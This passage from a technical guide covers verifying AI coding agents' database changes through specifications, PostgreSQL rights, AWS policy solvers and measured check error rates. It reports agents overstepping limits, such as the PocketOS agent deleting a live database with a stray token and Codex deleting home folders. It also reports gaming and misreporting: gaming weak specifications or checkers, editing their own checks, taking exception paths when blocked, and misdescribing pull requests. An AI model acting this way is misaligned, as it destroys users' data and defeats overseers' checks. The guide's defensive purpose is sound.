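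| Precondition: the list has fewer than zero entries | Any code at all |

The first is too weak. The second describes what the code does instead of what the shop wants, and a model could easily write it after reading the job and the old migration. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) classifies such specifications as "misled by the implementation". The third assumes that the problem never occurs, and nothing in the live system checks that assumption. The fourth is vacuous. No list has fewer than zero entries, so the contract guarantees nothing about any real run.

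Such errors are common even in benchmarks. In a random sample of successful solutions, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of specification errors in 10% of Verina, a set of Lean programming tasks, even though its makers had checked the specifications with tests. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an audit of Verina and a similar benchmark in which the strongest agents found further errors and sometimes proved corrected versions of the statements.

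Models can also learn to exploit weak specifications. Tan trained an open model by rewarding it whenever Dafny accepted its program, and its success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Part of that rise came from programs that satisfied a weak specification without doing the intended task. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and changed the training, the rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The tasks were different, so the gap between 58.1% and 31.1% doesn't measure how much of the first result was spurious.

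One reply to the objection is to keep specifications short enough for a person to read. *Intent Formalization* (2026) argues that one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions. The shop's frame condition is a single line that applies to every job, so a person can review it carefully once. But the cascade would be missing from the database model, which is longer and changes with every migration.

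A team can also test the specification itself. The shop should confirm that the nightly job fails the specification and that the version that spares customers with orders passes. It needs the failing case because, as *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out, a specification can be sufficient to verify one implementation and still permit wrong ones. On some of their hardest tasks, Zhao and colleagues also proved that each clause was free of contradictions and that dropping any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. The first of these proofs would expose the impossible precondition in the table, but neither would reveal a missing clause.

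Another approach is to translate the formal rule back into plain English. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) have a model do this without seeing the original requirement, so that it can't simply repeat it. A second model judges whether the description and the requirement mean the same thing. For the first row of the table, the description would mention only the number of orders, and a reader who knows that the shop must keep each order would notice the difference. The second model can make mistakes, so the shop should also have a person read the description.

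*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* proposes checking the translation without a judge. A model formalises the requirement separately in two purpose-built languages, and the system accepts the translations only if a solver proves them equivalent. The model is unlikely to make the same slip in both, because it has to express the rule differently in each. But if the English is ambiguous, the model may choose the same wrong reading twice. For example, both versions of "never run destructive operations" could forbid dropping a table but allow deleting a customer, and only somebody at the shop could say that this was not what they meant.

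## Checking permissions instead of code

A proof covers one piece of code, so the shop needs a new proof whenever that code changes. Permissions can replace much of this work. If the account that runs the code doesn't have permission to delete orders, the database rejects every direct attempt, whatever the code contains. The reviewer then has to check a short list of permissions instead of every job that uses the account.

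Clause C3 restricts the deployed role's rights on protected tables, so a checker can verify it by reading permissions instead of code. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the check reads a finite list of rights stored in the database and does not analyse a program's behaviour.

### The rights that put orders at risk

In PostgreSQL, the role that creates a table normally becomes its owner, and other roles can do nothing with the table until somebody grants them a right. `DELETE`, `TRUNCATE` and `UPDATE` are separate rights. But Crunchy Data's *5.8. Privileges*, a copy of the PostgreSQL manual, explains that the power to drop a table or any other object comes with owning it, so nobody can grant or revoke that power on its own. Members of the owning role inherit it.

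This query lists every role that can delete, truncate or drop the orders table through these rights:

```sql
SELECT r.rolname
FROM pg_roles r, pg_class t
WHERE t.oid = 'orders'::regclass
  AND (has_table_privilege(r.oid, t.oid, 'DELETE, TRUNCATE')
       OR pg_has_role(r.oid, t.relowner, 'MEMBER'));
```

The result always includes the database's administrators. If it also includes `shop_app`, the deployed role, the shop violates C3. The query takes inherited rights into account, but PostgreSQL can also let a role switch to another role without inheriting its rights, so the reviewer has to check which roles can switch to each role on the list. A schema's owner can also drop the tables in it, so `shop_app` must not own the schema.

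C3 leaves some other routes open:

| Effect | What makes it possible | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting orders | `UPDATE` on `orders` | Grant it for named columns only |
| Deleting orders through a stored function | `EXECUTE` on a function that runs with its owner's rights | Read each such function |
| Running other code with the owner's rights | `REFERENCES` on `orders` | Don't grant it |
| Adding code that runs when another role changes orders | `TRIGGER` on `orders` | Don't grant it |
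| Deleting orders through a cascade | `DELETE` on `customers` | Change the foreign key |

A role with the update right can set every total to zero without deleting a row. The application probably needs to update some things, such as whether the shop has dispatched an order. PostgreSQL can limit the right to particular columns:

```sql
REVOKE UPDATE ON orders FROM shop_app;
GRANT UPDATE (dispatched) ON orders TO shop_app;
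```

The job that sets totals to zero now fails with an error. It could still mark every order as dispatched, because its update permission covers the whole column and the database can't check whether a new value is true.

The `REFERENCES` right, which lets a role create foreign keys that point to a table, is riskier than it looks. According to a warning proposed for PostgreSQL's manual in July 2026, whoever creates such a key can get the database to call a function of their choice with the table owner's rights. Since the owner can delete orders, the function could too.

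### Why C3 doesn't stop the cascade

Even with C3 in force, the nightly job removes the 588 orders, because PostgreSQL carries out the cascade as the owner of `orders`.

Glasser's *No docs for interaction of ON DELETE/UPDATE and permissions* describes the same arrangement. He planned a table that only user A could write to, with a cascade from a table that only user B could write to. In his tests, B could delete rows from A's table through the cascade, and he found no explanation of this in the manual pages on rights and on creating tables. Glasser wanted this behaviour, but the shop has to prevent it.

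The bug report *BUG #16911* (Lane and Johnston, 2021) confirms that PostgreSQL enforces foreign keys with the permissions of the table's owner, not those of the user who gave the command. A superuser, who can normally do anything in a database, tried to delete a row and got a "permission denied" error because the owner had no access to the schema. Lane, a long-standing PostgreSQL developer, called this "operating as designed".

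The remedy is the same change to the foreign key that lets the repaired job pass C1:

```sql
ALTER TABLE orders
  DROP CONSTRAINT orders_customer_id_fkey,
  ADD FOREIGN KEY (customer_id) REFERENCES customers (id)
    ON DELETE RESTRICT;
```

The original job now fails if it selects even one customer with orders. Because a single `DELETE` takes effect completely or not at all, the job doesn't delete the inactive customers without orders either. The developer would notice the error and need the version that skips customers with orders.

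The foreign key stops a deletion of customers from reaching their orders, but it doesn't stop `DELETE FROM orders`. C3 stops that command. It also prevents the deployed role from restoring the cascade, because only the table's owner can change its foreign keys.

### Checking a cloud policy with a solver

Permissions for cloud services are more complicated than those for databases, which are fairly easy to list. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a policy is a list of statements that allow or deny actions on resources such as servers and databases. A statement can contain wildcards and conditions, and a request succeeds only if at least one statement allows it and none denies it.

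Suppose the shop hosts its database on AWS and gives a maintenance program this policy, with the resource names shortened:

```json
[
  { "Effect": "Allow", "Action": "rds:*", "Resource": "*" },
  { "Effect": "Deny",  "Action": "rds:DeleteDBInstance",
    "Resource": "db:shop" }
]
```

The first statement allows every action of RDS, AWS's database service. The second denies deleting the database `shop`.

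AWS analyses such policies with a tool called Zelkova, which Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe. Zelkova translates a policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy grants. If a is the action and r the resource, the shop's policy becomes:

allowed(a, r) = (a begins with "rds:") ∧ ¬(a = "rds:DeleteDBInstance" ∧ r = "db:shop")

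A solver, the kind of program Dafny uses for its proofs, then looks for a forbidden request that makes the formula true. For the deletion of `db:shop`, both bracketed parts are true, so the formula becomes true ∧ ¬true. This is false, so the policy doesn't allow the deletion.

Suppose a coding agent changes the resource in the second statement to `db:shop-*` to protect the shop's test copies as well. The new pattern requires a hyphen, so it no longer matches `db:shop`. The formula becomes true ∧ ¬false, and the policy allows the deletion. A search for a statement that denies `DeleteDBInstance` would still find one.

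AWS offers this analysis to customers as custom policy checks, and two of them suit the shop:

- The first asks whether a policy grants any action on a list, which can also name the resources to check. According to AWS's *CheckAccessNotGranted* (2025), a pass means that the policy allows none of the listed access, and a fail means that it might allow some.
- The second compares a new policy with an existing one. AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* defines a pass as meaning that the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't.

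The agent's edit fails both checks. For the second, Zelkova tests whether the new formula implies the old one. Deleting `db:shop` is a counterexample because only the new policy allows it.

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* shows how to run both checks whenever a developer proposes a change. In one example, a developer adds the permission `dynamodb:Delete*`, and a ban on `dynamodb:DeleteTable` catches it even though the policy doesn't contain that exact name. In another, the old policy lets people stop only servers labelled with their own name. The new version drops that condition, so it fails the comparison.

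Conditions can also be weaker than they look. Backes and colleagues describe a message queue whose policy appears to accept messages only from one named source. The condition uses an operator that checks the source only if the request states one, so anybody can send a message by leaving out the source. Zelkova correctly reports the queue as open to anyone. Simpler tools that search for risky patterns can miss such cases because they don't fully account for what the policy means.

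In theory, wildcards make these questions very hard to answer, but Zelkova answered 99% of a million randomly chosen ones within 160 milliseconds. If its solvers run out of time, it returns "unknown".

#### What a pass leaves out

The shop's original policy passes the first check if the list contains only `rds:DeleteDBInstance`. But it also allows `rds:DeleteDBSnapshot`, which deletes a saved backup, and `rds:ModifyDBInstance`, which can set a new administrator password. A program with that password could log in and delete the orders, whatever rights `shop_app` has. Comparing a new policy with an old one misses the deletion if the old policy already allowed it, because the new policy grants nothing new. AWS therefore suggests comparing against a reference policy that sets the maximum access anyone may have.

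Each check also covers only one policy at a time, and *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) shows that the results of separate checks can't always be combined. In its example, a role in one AWS account requests to read a file store that belongs to another account. The store's policy grants access to the role's account but doesn't name the role. Analysed alone, that policy appears to deny the request. But if the role's own policy also grants access, AWS allows the request, because the account has passed its permission on to the role.

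Barnett and colleagues built a model of how AWS combines policies, and it agreed with the real system on all of about 1,500 generated tests. The tests also revealed two cases that AWS's documentation had described incompletely, so a careful reader could have predicted the wrong result.

AWS's policies control the database server but not the rows inside it. The shop would need this analysis to protect the server and its backups, and C3 to protect the orders table.

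### The PocketOS deletion

None of these checks helps if the agent finds a credential that the shop forgot to include. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* is the founder's account, written before anyone had recovered the data.

The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Claude Opus 4.6. While working on a routine task in the staging environment, the company's test system, it found that a credential didn't match. To fix this, it set out to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for an API token, a secret text that authorises requests, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine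 seconds.

PocketOS had rules in writing. When the agent explained the deletion afterwards, it quoted a rule against guessing and one that began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands". Crane says these match Cursor's published instructions and his project's own rules. Read literally, the second rule covers commands for git, a tool for tracking versions of code, not storage volumes. The agent applied it to the volume only after the deletion. As in the Replit incident, a model's account of its own motives is weak evidence of why it acted, but the rules didn't stop the request.

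Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that he had no idea it could also delete volumes. He also writes that every Railway token had unlimited power, which Abdelwahab disputes in Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. This token had access to the whole account, but Railway also offered tokens limited to one workspace, or to one project and environment. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which kind to choose.

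Both descriptions may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, but he doesn't say they limit which operations it allows. A token restricted to staging would probably have prevented the loss, but one for managing the live site's domains would presumably have needed access to production and might still have been able to delete the volume.

Railway's API required no confirmation. Its website delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but deletions requested directly through the API took effect immediately. Railway already knew about this difference. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier, and an employee explained in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the delay applied only to the website.

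The backups appeared to be gone as well. Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, and according to the documentation Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups. He restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails.

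Railway later recovered the database. Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate off-site backups for disasters, and that the customer got all its data back. The old API route's cascading delete had made the backups look unavailable. Railway has since given the API the same 48-hour delay and now also delays deleting backups.

The delay keeps a mistaken deletion from being immediately permanent, but the agent could still take a live service offline. Crane wants a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as one sent by text message. He also suggests a box where somebody types the volume's name, but this would be weaker because an agent can type a name.

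### The Codex file deletions

A coding agent running on a developer's computer often has the same permissions as the developer. In July 2026, users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, the investor Matt Shumer said he had lost almost all the files on his Mac. The developer Bruno Lemos said the model, running in full access mode, had deleted his entire production database.

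OpenAI investigated a handful of reports of these deletions. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, they happened most often when users had enabled full access and were running Codex without a sandbox or an option called auto review (reproduced in Willison, 2026). A sandbox is an operating system restriction on what a program can reach. Sottiaux explained that the model tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's personal folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real folder by mistake.

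Such a mistake is easy to make if an agent runs its commands in separate shells. The first command below sets `$HOME` to a new temporary folder, and the second is meant to remove that folder:

```sh
export HOME=$(mktemp -d)
rm -rf "$HOME"
```

In a single shell, this is harmless. If the second command runs in a new shell, `$HOME` has its original value again and the command deletes the user's files. A reviewer who saw only the second line couldn't tell which folder it would remove. In a sandbox that allows writing only to the project and a temporary folder, the operating system would block the deletion whatever the value of `$HOME`.

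OpenAI's explanation fits the loss of personal files better than the loss of a production database, because deleting a home folder wouldn't normally delete a production database. Sottiaux described the most common circumstances, so other causes may exist. A file sandbox would do little to protect a remote database if the agent could still reach the network and had a password with delete rights.

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but wrong even in the unprotected mode. OpenAI said it was updating its documentation, steering users towards safer permission modes and adding safeguards. A handful of reports can't establish how often deletions happen, since many users may not have reported a loss. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 on OpenAI's test of avoiding destructive actions, so nobody should have relied on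 the model alone to avoid them.

### Approval prompts and command filters

Many coding agents can ask the user before they run a command, or check each command against a list of allowed and forbidden ones. Both methods can stop a destructive command that the agent's permissions would allow. They also take less setup than separate roles and policies, which makes them useful on a developer's own computer.

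An approval prompt is useful only if it gives the user enough information to judge the command. The request that deleted PocketOS's database identified the volume by a string of letters and numbers, so a person would have had to look up what it contained. `DELETE FROM customers` doesn't show any effect on orders, and `rm -rf "$HOME"` doesn't show which folder `$HOME` refers to. A prompt that listed the effect, such as "deletes the live database and its backups", would give the user much more to judge. Frequent prompts also reduce attention, so a user who has approved fifty harmless commands may approve the next one without reading it.

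Command filters don't get tired, but they match the text of a command, and an agent can often get the same result with a different command. For example, ContextCov's wrappers miss a program that the agent starts by its full path. A filter that blocked deletions through Railway's command-line program would have missed the PocketOS deletion, because the agent used `curl`, a general program for sending web requests. The filter would have needed another rule for `curl`, and perhaps a third for a Python script that sent the same request.

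Permissions avoid this problem because the database or hosting service checks the operation itself, whichever program requests it. If a role lacks the delete right, the database refuses its delete requests whether they come from `psql`, a Python script or a nightly job. But if a role legitimately needs a command, permissions won't stop it from running that command at the wrong time, so a prompt is still worth having for such commands.

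### What restricted rights cost

For the exceptions that C5 allows, the shop needs a second role that can delete orders, for a person to use after the approval. The agent must not be able to read that role's password, or it could use the role to delete orders without approval. The shop could instead create a stored function that deletes one approved order and records who asked for it. The deployed role would need only the right to call the function, but a reviewer would have to verify the function's code, including its check of the approval.

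C3 doesn't cover migrations, so the shop still has to check each one against C1 and rehearse it. But the nightly job and all other code that runs as `shop_app` need much less checking for this one constraint.

Rights are also coarse. The right to delete from `customers` covers every customer, whereas the shop wants to allow deleting only inactive customers who have no orders. PostgreSQL can express this with row-level security, which checks a condition on each row before a role can delete it. With the right condition, the original nightly job would run without an error and delete only customers who have no orders. But the condition is itself code that somebody has to verify, and the developer might not notice that the job had skipped hundreds of customers.

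Finding every credential is probably the hardest part to keep up. A new token takes a minute to create and can lie forgotten in a file for years, as the one at PocketOS might have. Wisp's agent also used credentials from an old debugging session. The shop should search its repositories and developers' machines for database passwords and API tokens, then check whether each one can delete the orders, the database or the backups. It can remove any that do, or replace them with credentials that have narrower permissions.

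Using short-lived credentials leaves fewer valid ones for an agent to find. Abdelwahab recommends connecting agents through a Railway service that leaves no tokens on disk and lets users choose which projects an agent can reach. He overstates its safety when he claims that its fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An agent that uses the service can still read an old token from a file and send it to the API directly, as the agent at PocketOS did.

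## How far to trust a pass

Any check can pass code that breaks the constraint being checked. How often that happens depends on the check's error rates and on how many of the changes broke the constraint.

### From error rates to the value of a pass

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 generated changes violate a constraint. A check catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 4% of conforming changes. These rates are assumptions, chosen to show the calculation:

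| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Conforming changes | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

Of the 922 changes that pass, 10 violate the constraint, or 1.1%. Before the check, the figure was 5%. In general, if b is the share of changes that violate the constraint, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate:

P(violation | pass) = bm / (bm + (1 − b)(1 − f))

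The risk that remains after a pass therefore depends on b as well as on the 20% miss rate. For changes that could realistically break a constraint, the starting estimate of b was between one in ten and one in three. If one in five of the changes that touch customer or order records violates the constraint, 5% of those that pass still violate it, which is about the same risk as for an unchecked change from the original 1,000.

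### Published rates that could replace the assumed ones

The assumed 5% is close to the rate in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which tested four coding agents with a written rules file and technical barriers. The agents tried to cross a barrier in 5 of 90 steps (5.6%).

For the check's own error rates, Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, tested 12 models as reviewers of hardware designs written in the language Verilog. Each model judged 114 correct and 114 faulty modules against their specifications. Eleven of the 12 missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but false alarm rates ranged from 2% to 59%. Jin and Chen provide similar rates for Python. This table applies some of these rates to the same 1,000 changes:

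| Source of the rates | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Flagged | Passed | Violations among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 20% | 4% | 78 | 922 | 10 (1.1%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Verilog | 3.5% | 1.8% | 65 | 935 | 2 (0.2%) |
| GPT-5.4, Verilog | 3.5% | 28.9% | 323 | 677 | 2 (0.3%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1, QuixBugs | 40% | 40% | 410 | 590 | 20 (3.4%) |

A pass from Haiku and a pass from GPT-5.4 would lower the risk by almost the same amount, but GPT-5.4 would raise about 275 false alarms and Haiku about 17. A pass from Mistral would lower the risk only from 5% to 3.4%.

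These rates are probably too favourable for the shop, because each reviewer had everything it needed in a single prompt.

Scanners without any project rules do far worse. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) planted 31 defects, mostly violations of project rules, in changes to open-source projects. Nine free analysis tools in their standard configurations found 8 of them. This 74% miss rate means a clean result would lower the risk from 5% to 3.8% at best. Wynter's company sells a competing checker, which found all 31, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

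### Adding a second check

Suppose the shop adds a second check that catches 60% of violations, and accepts only changes that pass both. If the two checks' misses are independent, the second catches 6 of the 10 violations the first missed, leaving 4. If the second check misses everything the first missed, all 10 remain. Knowing the two miss rates isn't enough to tell which case applies.

The second check also adds false alarms. If it wrongly flags 4% of conforming changes, independently of the first, the total rises from 38 to about 74.

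Reviewers based on language models tend to share blind spots, so multiplying their miss rates underestimates the chance that they all miss the same error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged a set of language questions, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions in the whole set would have been less than one. By the paper's measure, the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and found that using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. When Mahmud took five answers from each of three models, each model's five answers all agreed on 93% to 94% of the modules, and majority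 voting did not improve accuracy.

Checks that work in different ways are more likely to miss different things. A static check can miss a trigger that a rehearsal would reveal, and a rehearsal can miss a branch of code that the static check reads. But different checks can share an input. If somebody forgot to put the `refunds` table on the list of protected tables, the static check, the rehearsal and the permissions review can all pass without covering it.

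The shop can measure how much the two checks' misses overlap by running both checks on the same known violations. With 60 violations and the assumed rates, about 5 would pass both checks if the misses were independent, and 12 would if the second check missed everything the first did.

### Measuring the miss rate

The shop can measure how many violations a check misses by writing changes that it knows break the constraint, running the check on them and counting how many pass.

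Suppose the shop plants 60 violations and none passes. The true miss rate could still be above zero. If it were m, the chance of catching all 60 would be (1 − m)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − m)^60 = 0.05, so m ≈ 0.049

The shop can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of plants gives a quick approximation of this bound. If one of the 60 plants passes, the bound rises to 7.7%. Yang and colleagues used a stricter, two-sided bound for their results of 0 out of 30, which gives 6% for 0 out of 60.

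The bound applies only to violations like the planted ones. Sixty copies of `DELETE FROM orders` with different dates test one ability 60 times. The shop could instead plant ten violations in each of six forms:

- a direct deletion from `orders`
- a deletion from another table that cascades to `orders`
- a command that empties or drops the table
- a deletion inside a longer statement, such as one that starts with `WITH`
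- a command whose table name comes from a variable
- a trigger or stored function that deletes orders

Catching all ten planted violations of one form bounds the miss rate for that form at only 26%. The overall bound of 5% also assumes that real violations occur in about the same proportions as the planted ones. If most real violations are cascades, the shop should plant more cascades.

A planted change may be harmless. In *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026), 9 of 65 planted changes that the tests had not detected did not alter the program's behavior. Mahmud removed six supposedly faulty modules after finding that they worked correctly. Those six had accounted for half of all the apparent misses. The shop should try each planted change beforehand to confirm that it causes lost orders.

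A check can also flag a planted violation for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty modules in Mahmud's study but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. The shop should count a catch only if the report identifies the planted violation. The set should also include conforming changes, such as the repaired nightly job, so the shop can measure false alarms.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

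Mutation testing evaluates tests by running them on code with deliberate changes. A program makes small changes to working code, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or removing a statement, and runs the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. If all the tests pass on a mutant, they didn't detect the change, and developers may need to add a test.

There is good evidence that mutants are useful for this purpose. In *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021), Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues studied 1,502 high-priority bugs that Google's developers had fixed. They generated mutants of the code before and after each fix. For 70% of the bugs, at least one mutant survived the old tests but failed the tests that came with the fix. Seeing that mutant earlier might have led developers to write the test that would have exposed the bug.

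The other 30% are more relevant to the nightly job. Petrović and colleagues examined 50 of those bugs and found that 23 had no obvious kind of mutant that could represent them. Some came from configuration, and others from errors in a higher-level specification. The nightly job's fault is similar, because it depends on the cascade.

Reviewers seem to find planted faults more easily than real ones. The earlier contrast between planted defects and agents' own mistakes mixed different kinds of code, but Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 designs. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real faults written by language models and 9 of 504 planted ones (mutants). Testing with mutants alone would have given about a third of the real miss rate, possibly because a mutant changes one visible symbol, whereas a model's own faulty code was written to look right.

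The shop can get more realistic planted faults by asking several models for clean-up jobs without telling them the constraint, then keeping those that lose orders in a rehearsal. It can also ask a model to write jobs that violate the constraint on purpose. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) found that models can write faults that fixed mutation rules would not produce, but warns that these are not automatically representative or reproducible. The shop should therefore save the planted faults as files and use the same set each time.

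### Alarms that people ignore

A violation can also get through if the check catches it but nobody acts on the alarm. In the worked case, the check wrongly flags only 4% of conforming changes, but 38 of its 78 alarms are false. A developer who finds that about half the alarms are false has reason to stop reading them carefully.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* defines an "effective false positive" as any report that developers don't act on, even if the fault is real. In 2018, Google required that these make up less than 10% of the reports from checks that comment during code review, and allowed none from checks that stop code from compiling. If more than 10% of the responses to a review check were complaints that it was not useful, the team responsible switched it off until somebody improved it.

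To meet a 10% limit, the assumed check could raise at most 4 false alarms alongside its 40 real ones, so its false alarm rate would have to fall from 4% to below 0.5%. *Long-term Static Analysis Rule Quality Monitoring Using True Negatives*, by Luo, Mukherjee and colleagues, cites a looser threshold from the company Coverity, whose experience suggested that developers ignore a tool once they consider more than 30% of its reports false. The assumed check exceeds that threshold too.

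People also ignore accurate warnings when the faults are minor or the timing is bad. In 2009, Google's engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a Java analysis tool during a company-wide effort and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but only 16% of the warnings led to a fix. Many described real faults that weren't important enough to fix. According to Luo and colleagues, Facebook's developers fixed about 20% of findings that arrived separately from their work, and over 70% when the same findings appeared during code review.

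The shop should therefore let a check block a change only if the check's alarms are nearly always right and the constraint matters. A reviewer can look at less certain alarms before they reach the developer. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* also recommends limiting the number of findings per change and requiring evidence for each, such as a failing test.

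#### What agents do with alarms

Agents may respond to an alarm by removing the feature that caused it. Wynter gave three Claude models the checker's findings on 25 defective changes, with five runs per change. When the checker did not report deleted files, Claude Sonnet 5.5 got rid of the defect in 97% of runs but repaired it in only 74%. In the other runs where the defect was gone, it had removed or emptied a file that the change was supposed to add, or undone a renaming. An agent could likewise make the nightly job pass by deleting it, so the shop also has to check that the code still does what was originally requested.

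In another case, a change had broken four calls to a function, but the checker reported only one. In four of its five runs, the smallest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, fixed only that call, and the checker passed the change with three calls still broken. A pass after a repair therefore doesn't show whether the code still has violations that the check can't detect. The shop should have the agent look for similar cases, and then run every check again, because the repair is new code.

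### Keeping the checks up to date

A check can become worse without anybody editing it. If a migration adds a `refunds` table that the accounts need, a list of protected tables written last year will not include it. The shop can prevent this by classifying every table as protected or unprotected in a table called `table_policy`, and running this query after each migration:

```sql
SELECT tablename FROM pg_tables WHERE schemaname = 'public'
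EXCEPT
SELECT tablename FROM table_policy;
```

Comparing the main schema with the list of classified tables finds every table that nobody has classified. The shop can block the migration until somebody does. The opposite comparison finds entries for tables that no longer exist. These entries matter because, if somebody renames `orders`, a check that looks for the old name will pass every deletion from the renamed table.

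A long run of passes may also mean that the check has stopped examining anything. Luo and colleagues measure whether developers have learned a rule by counting how often code contains something relevant to the rule and still passes. The shop could use the same count to test the check. If last month's changes included several `DELETE` statements but the check recorded none, it is probably reading the wrong files.

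The shop should rerun the planted violations whenever it changes the check, the database system, or a reviewer's model or prompt. Even a small change to a prompt can affect a reviewer's accuracy. When Mahmud had three models give their reason before their verdict, and changed nothing else, their accuracy rose by an average of 8 percentage points.

#### Changes that edit their own check

A coding agent with access to the whole repository can make a failing change pass by editing the check, its configuration or the list of tables. It may do so in good faith, for instance because it takes the alarm for a fault in the check. In Wynter's experiment, the project's rule files were read-only for the agents. The shop can also list any edits to its checks before it runs them:

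```sh
git diff --name-only origin/main...HEAD -- checks/ .github/
```

This command prints the files in `checks/` and `.github/` that differ from the approved main version. `checks/` holds the checks, and `.github/` holds the instructions for running them. If the command prints anything, the owner of the checks has to approve those edits separately. The command must run from a place the agent can't edit, using the checks from the main version. Otherwise the agent could remove the command along with the check.

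The extra approvals would probably be rare. In *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) found that about 4.5% of agents' pull requests changed both application code and deployment files. The share of pull requests that alter checks could differ.

### Exceptions under C5

Sometimes the shop has to break its own rule. Suppose a fault in the checkout has created 37 duplicate orders, and the accountants want them removed. Clauses C1 and C4 forbid the deletion, so it needs an exception under C5. A usable record adds a few details to the four that the clause names:

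| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Clauses | C1 and C4 |
| Exact change | Commit `8f3c2a1`, file `remove_duplicates.sql` |
| Table and rows | `orders`, 37 rows listed by id |
| Reason | Duplicates from the checkout fault, confirmed by the accountants |
| Approver | A named person other than the change's author |
| Tested backup | Last night's copy, restored this morning, contains all 37 rows |
| Expiry | After one run, or at the end of today |

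A commit is a saved version of the code, and Git computes its identifier from the contents. If an agent edits the file after the approval, even to correct a comment, the new commit has a different identifier and the exception no longer applies. If the exception weren't tied to the identifier, the agent could loosen the condition in the `DELETE` and run code that nobody had approved.

Approvers cannot safely rely on an agent's description of a change instead of reading the code. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that these descriptions can understate what a change does or claim edits the agent never made. Serious mismatches affected only 1.7% of pull requests, but an approver who read only the description could not tell which ones.

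The commit identifies the code but not the data it will run on. A condition that matches 37 orders in the morning might match 60 by the evening, so the record lists the ids of the matching orders. In a rehearsal, the comparison under C4 should then return exactly those 37 orders, and any other missing order is an ordinary violation.

The expiry date limits how much can change between approval and use. The exception should also lapse if someone changes the table's structure or one of the listed orders, because the approver judged them as they were at the time. If the shop keeps needing the same exception, it should change the constraint and review the new wording.

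The agent must not be able to create or edit the record. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) classified 178 rule violations by the route the agent took in simulated work. In 52, the agent used an exception path after finding the normal one blocked.

Developers can also make an exception without calling it one. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) describes developers who accept a review comment as valid but postpone the correction to a later change. Postponing may be fine if the comment is about an awkward variable name. If the comment reports a violation of C1, merging the change is an exception and needs the same record.

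### The record for each constraint

The reviewer should leave a separate entry for each constraint, because "approved" doesn't tell a later reader which rules somebody checked. For the repaired nightly job, after the change to the foreign key, two of the entries could read:

| | C1: no deletion that reaches orders | C4: orders unchanged in rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Version checked | Job at commit `b41d09e`, production structure read today | The same commit, last night's backup |
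| Method | SQL parser with the graph of references, version 14 | Run with the production role, comparison of whole rows |
| Result | Pass. The job deletes only from `customers`, which has no cascade to `orders` | Pass. All 1,000,000 orders are present and unchanged |
| Not covered | Triggers and stored functions | Orders placed since the backup, requests to outside companies |
| Who accepted the remainder | The database maintainer, who read the two triggers on `customers` | The head of accounts |

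The version recorded with a pass has to cover the code, the database structure and the check, since a change to any of them can make the result out of date. If the check's miss rate has been measured, the description of the method should include the result, for example "60 planted violations, none passed", along with the kinds of violations planted.

The reviewer should record what the check did not cover, even when the result is a pass. "None" is almost never true, and an empty entry usually means nobody thought about it. The person who accepts these gaps must understand the possible loss and have the authority to accept it, which rules out the coding agent and often the developer. For changes to sensitive logic such as payments, SRLabs recommends a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on the tools' output.

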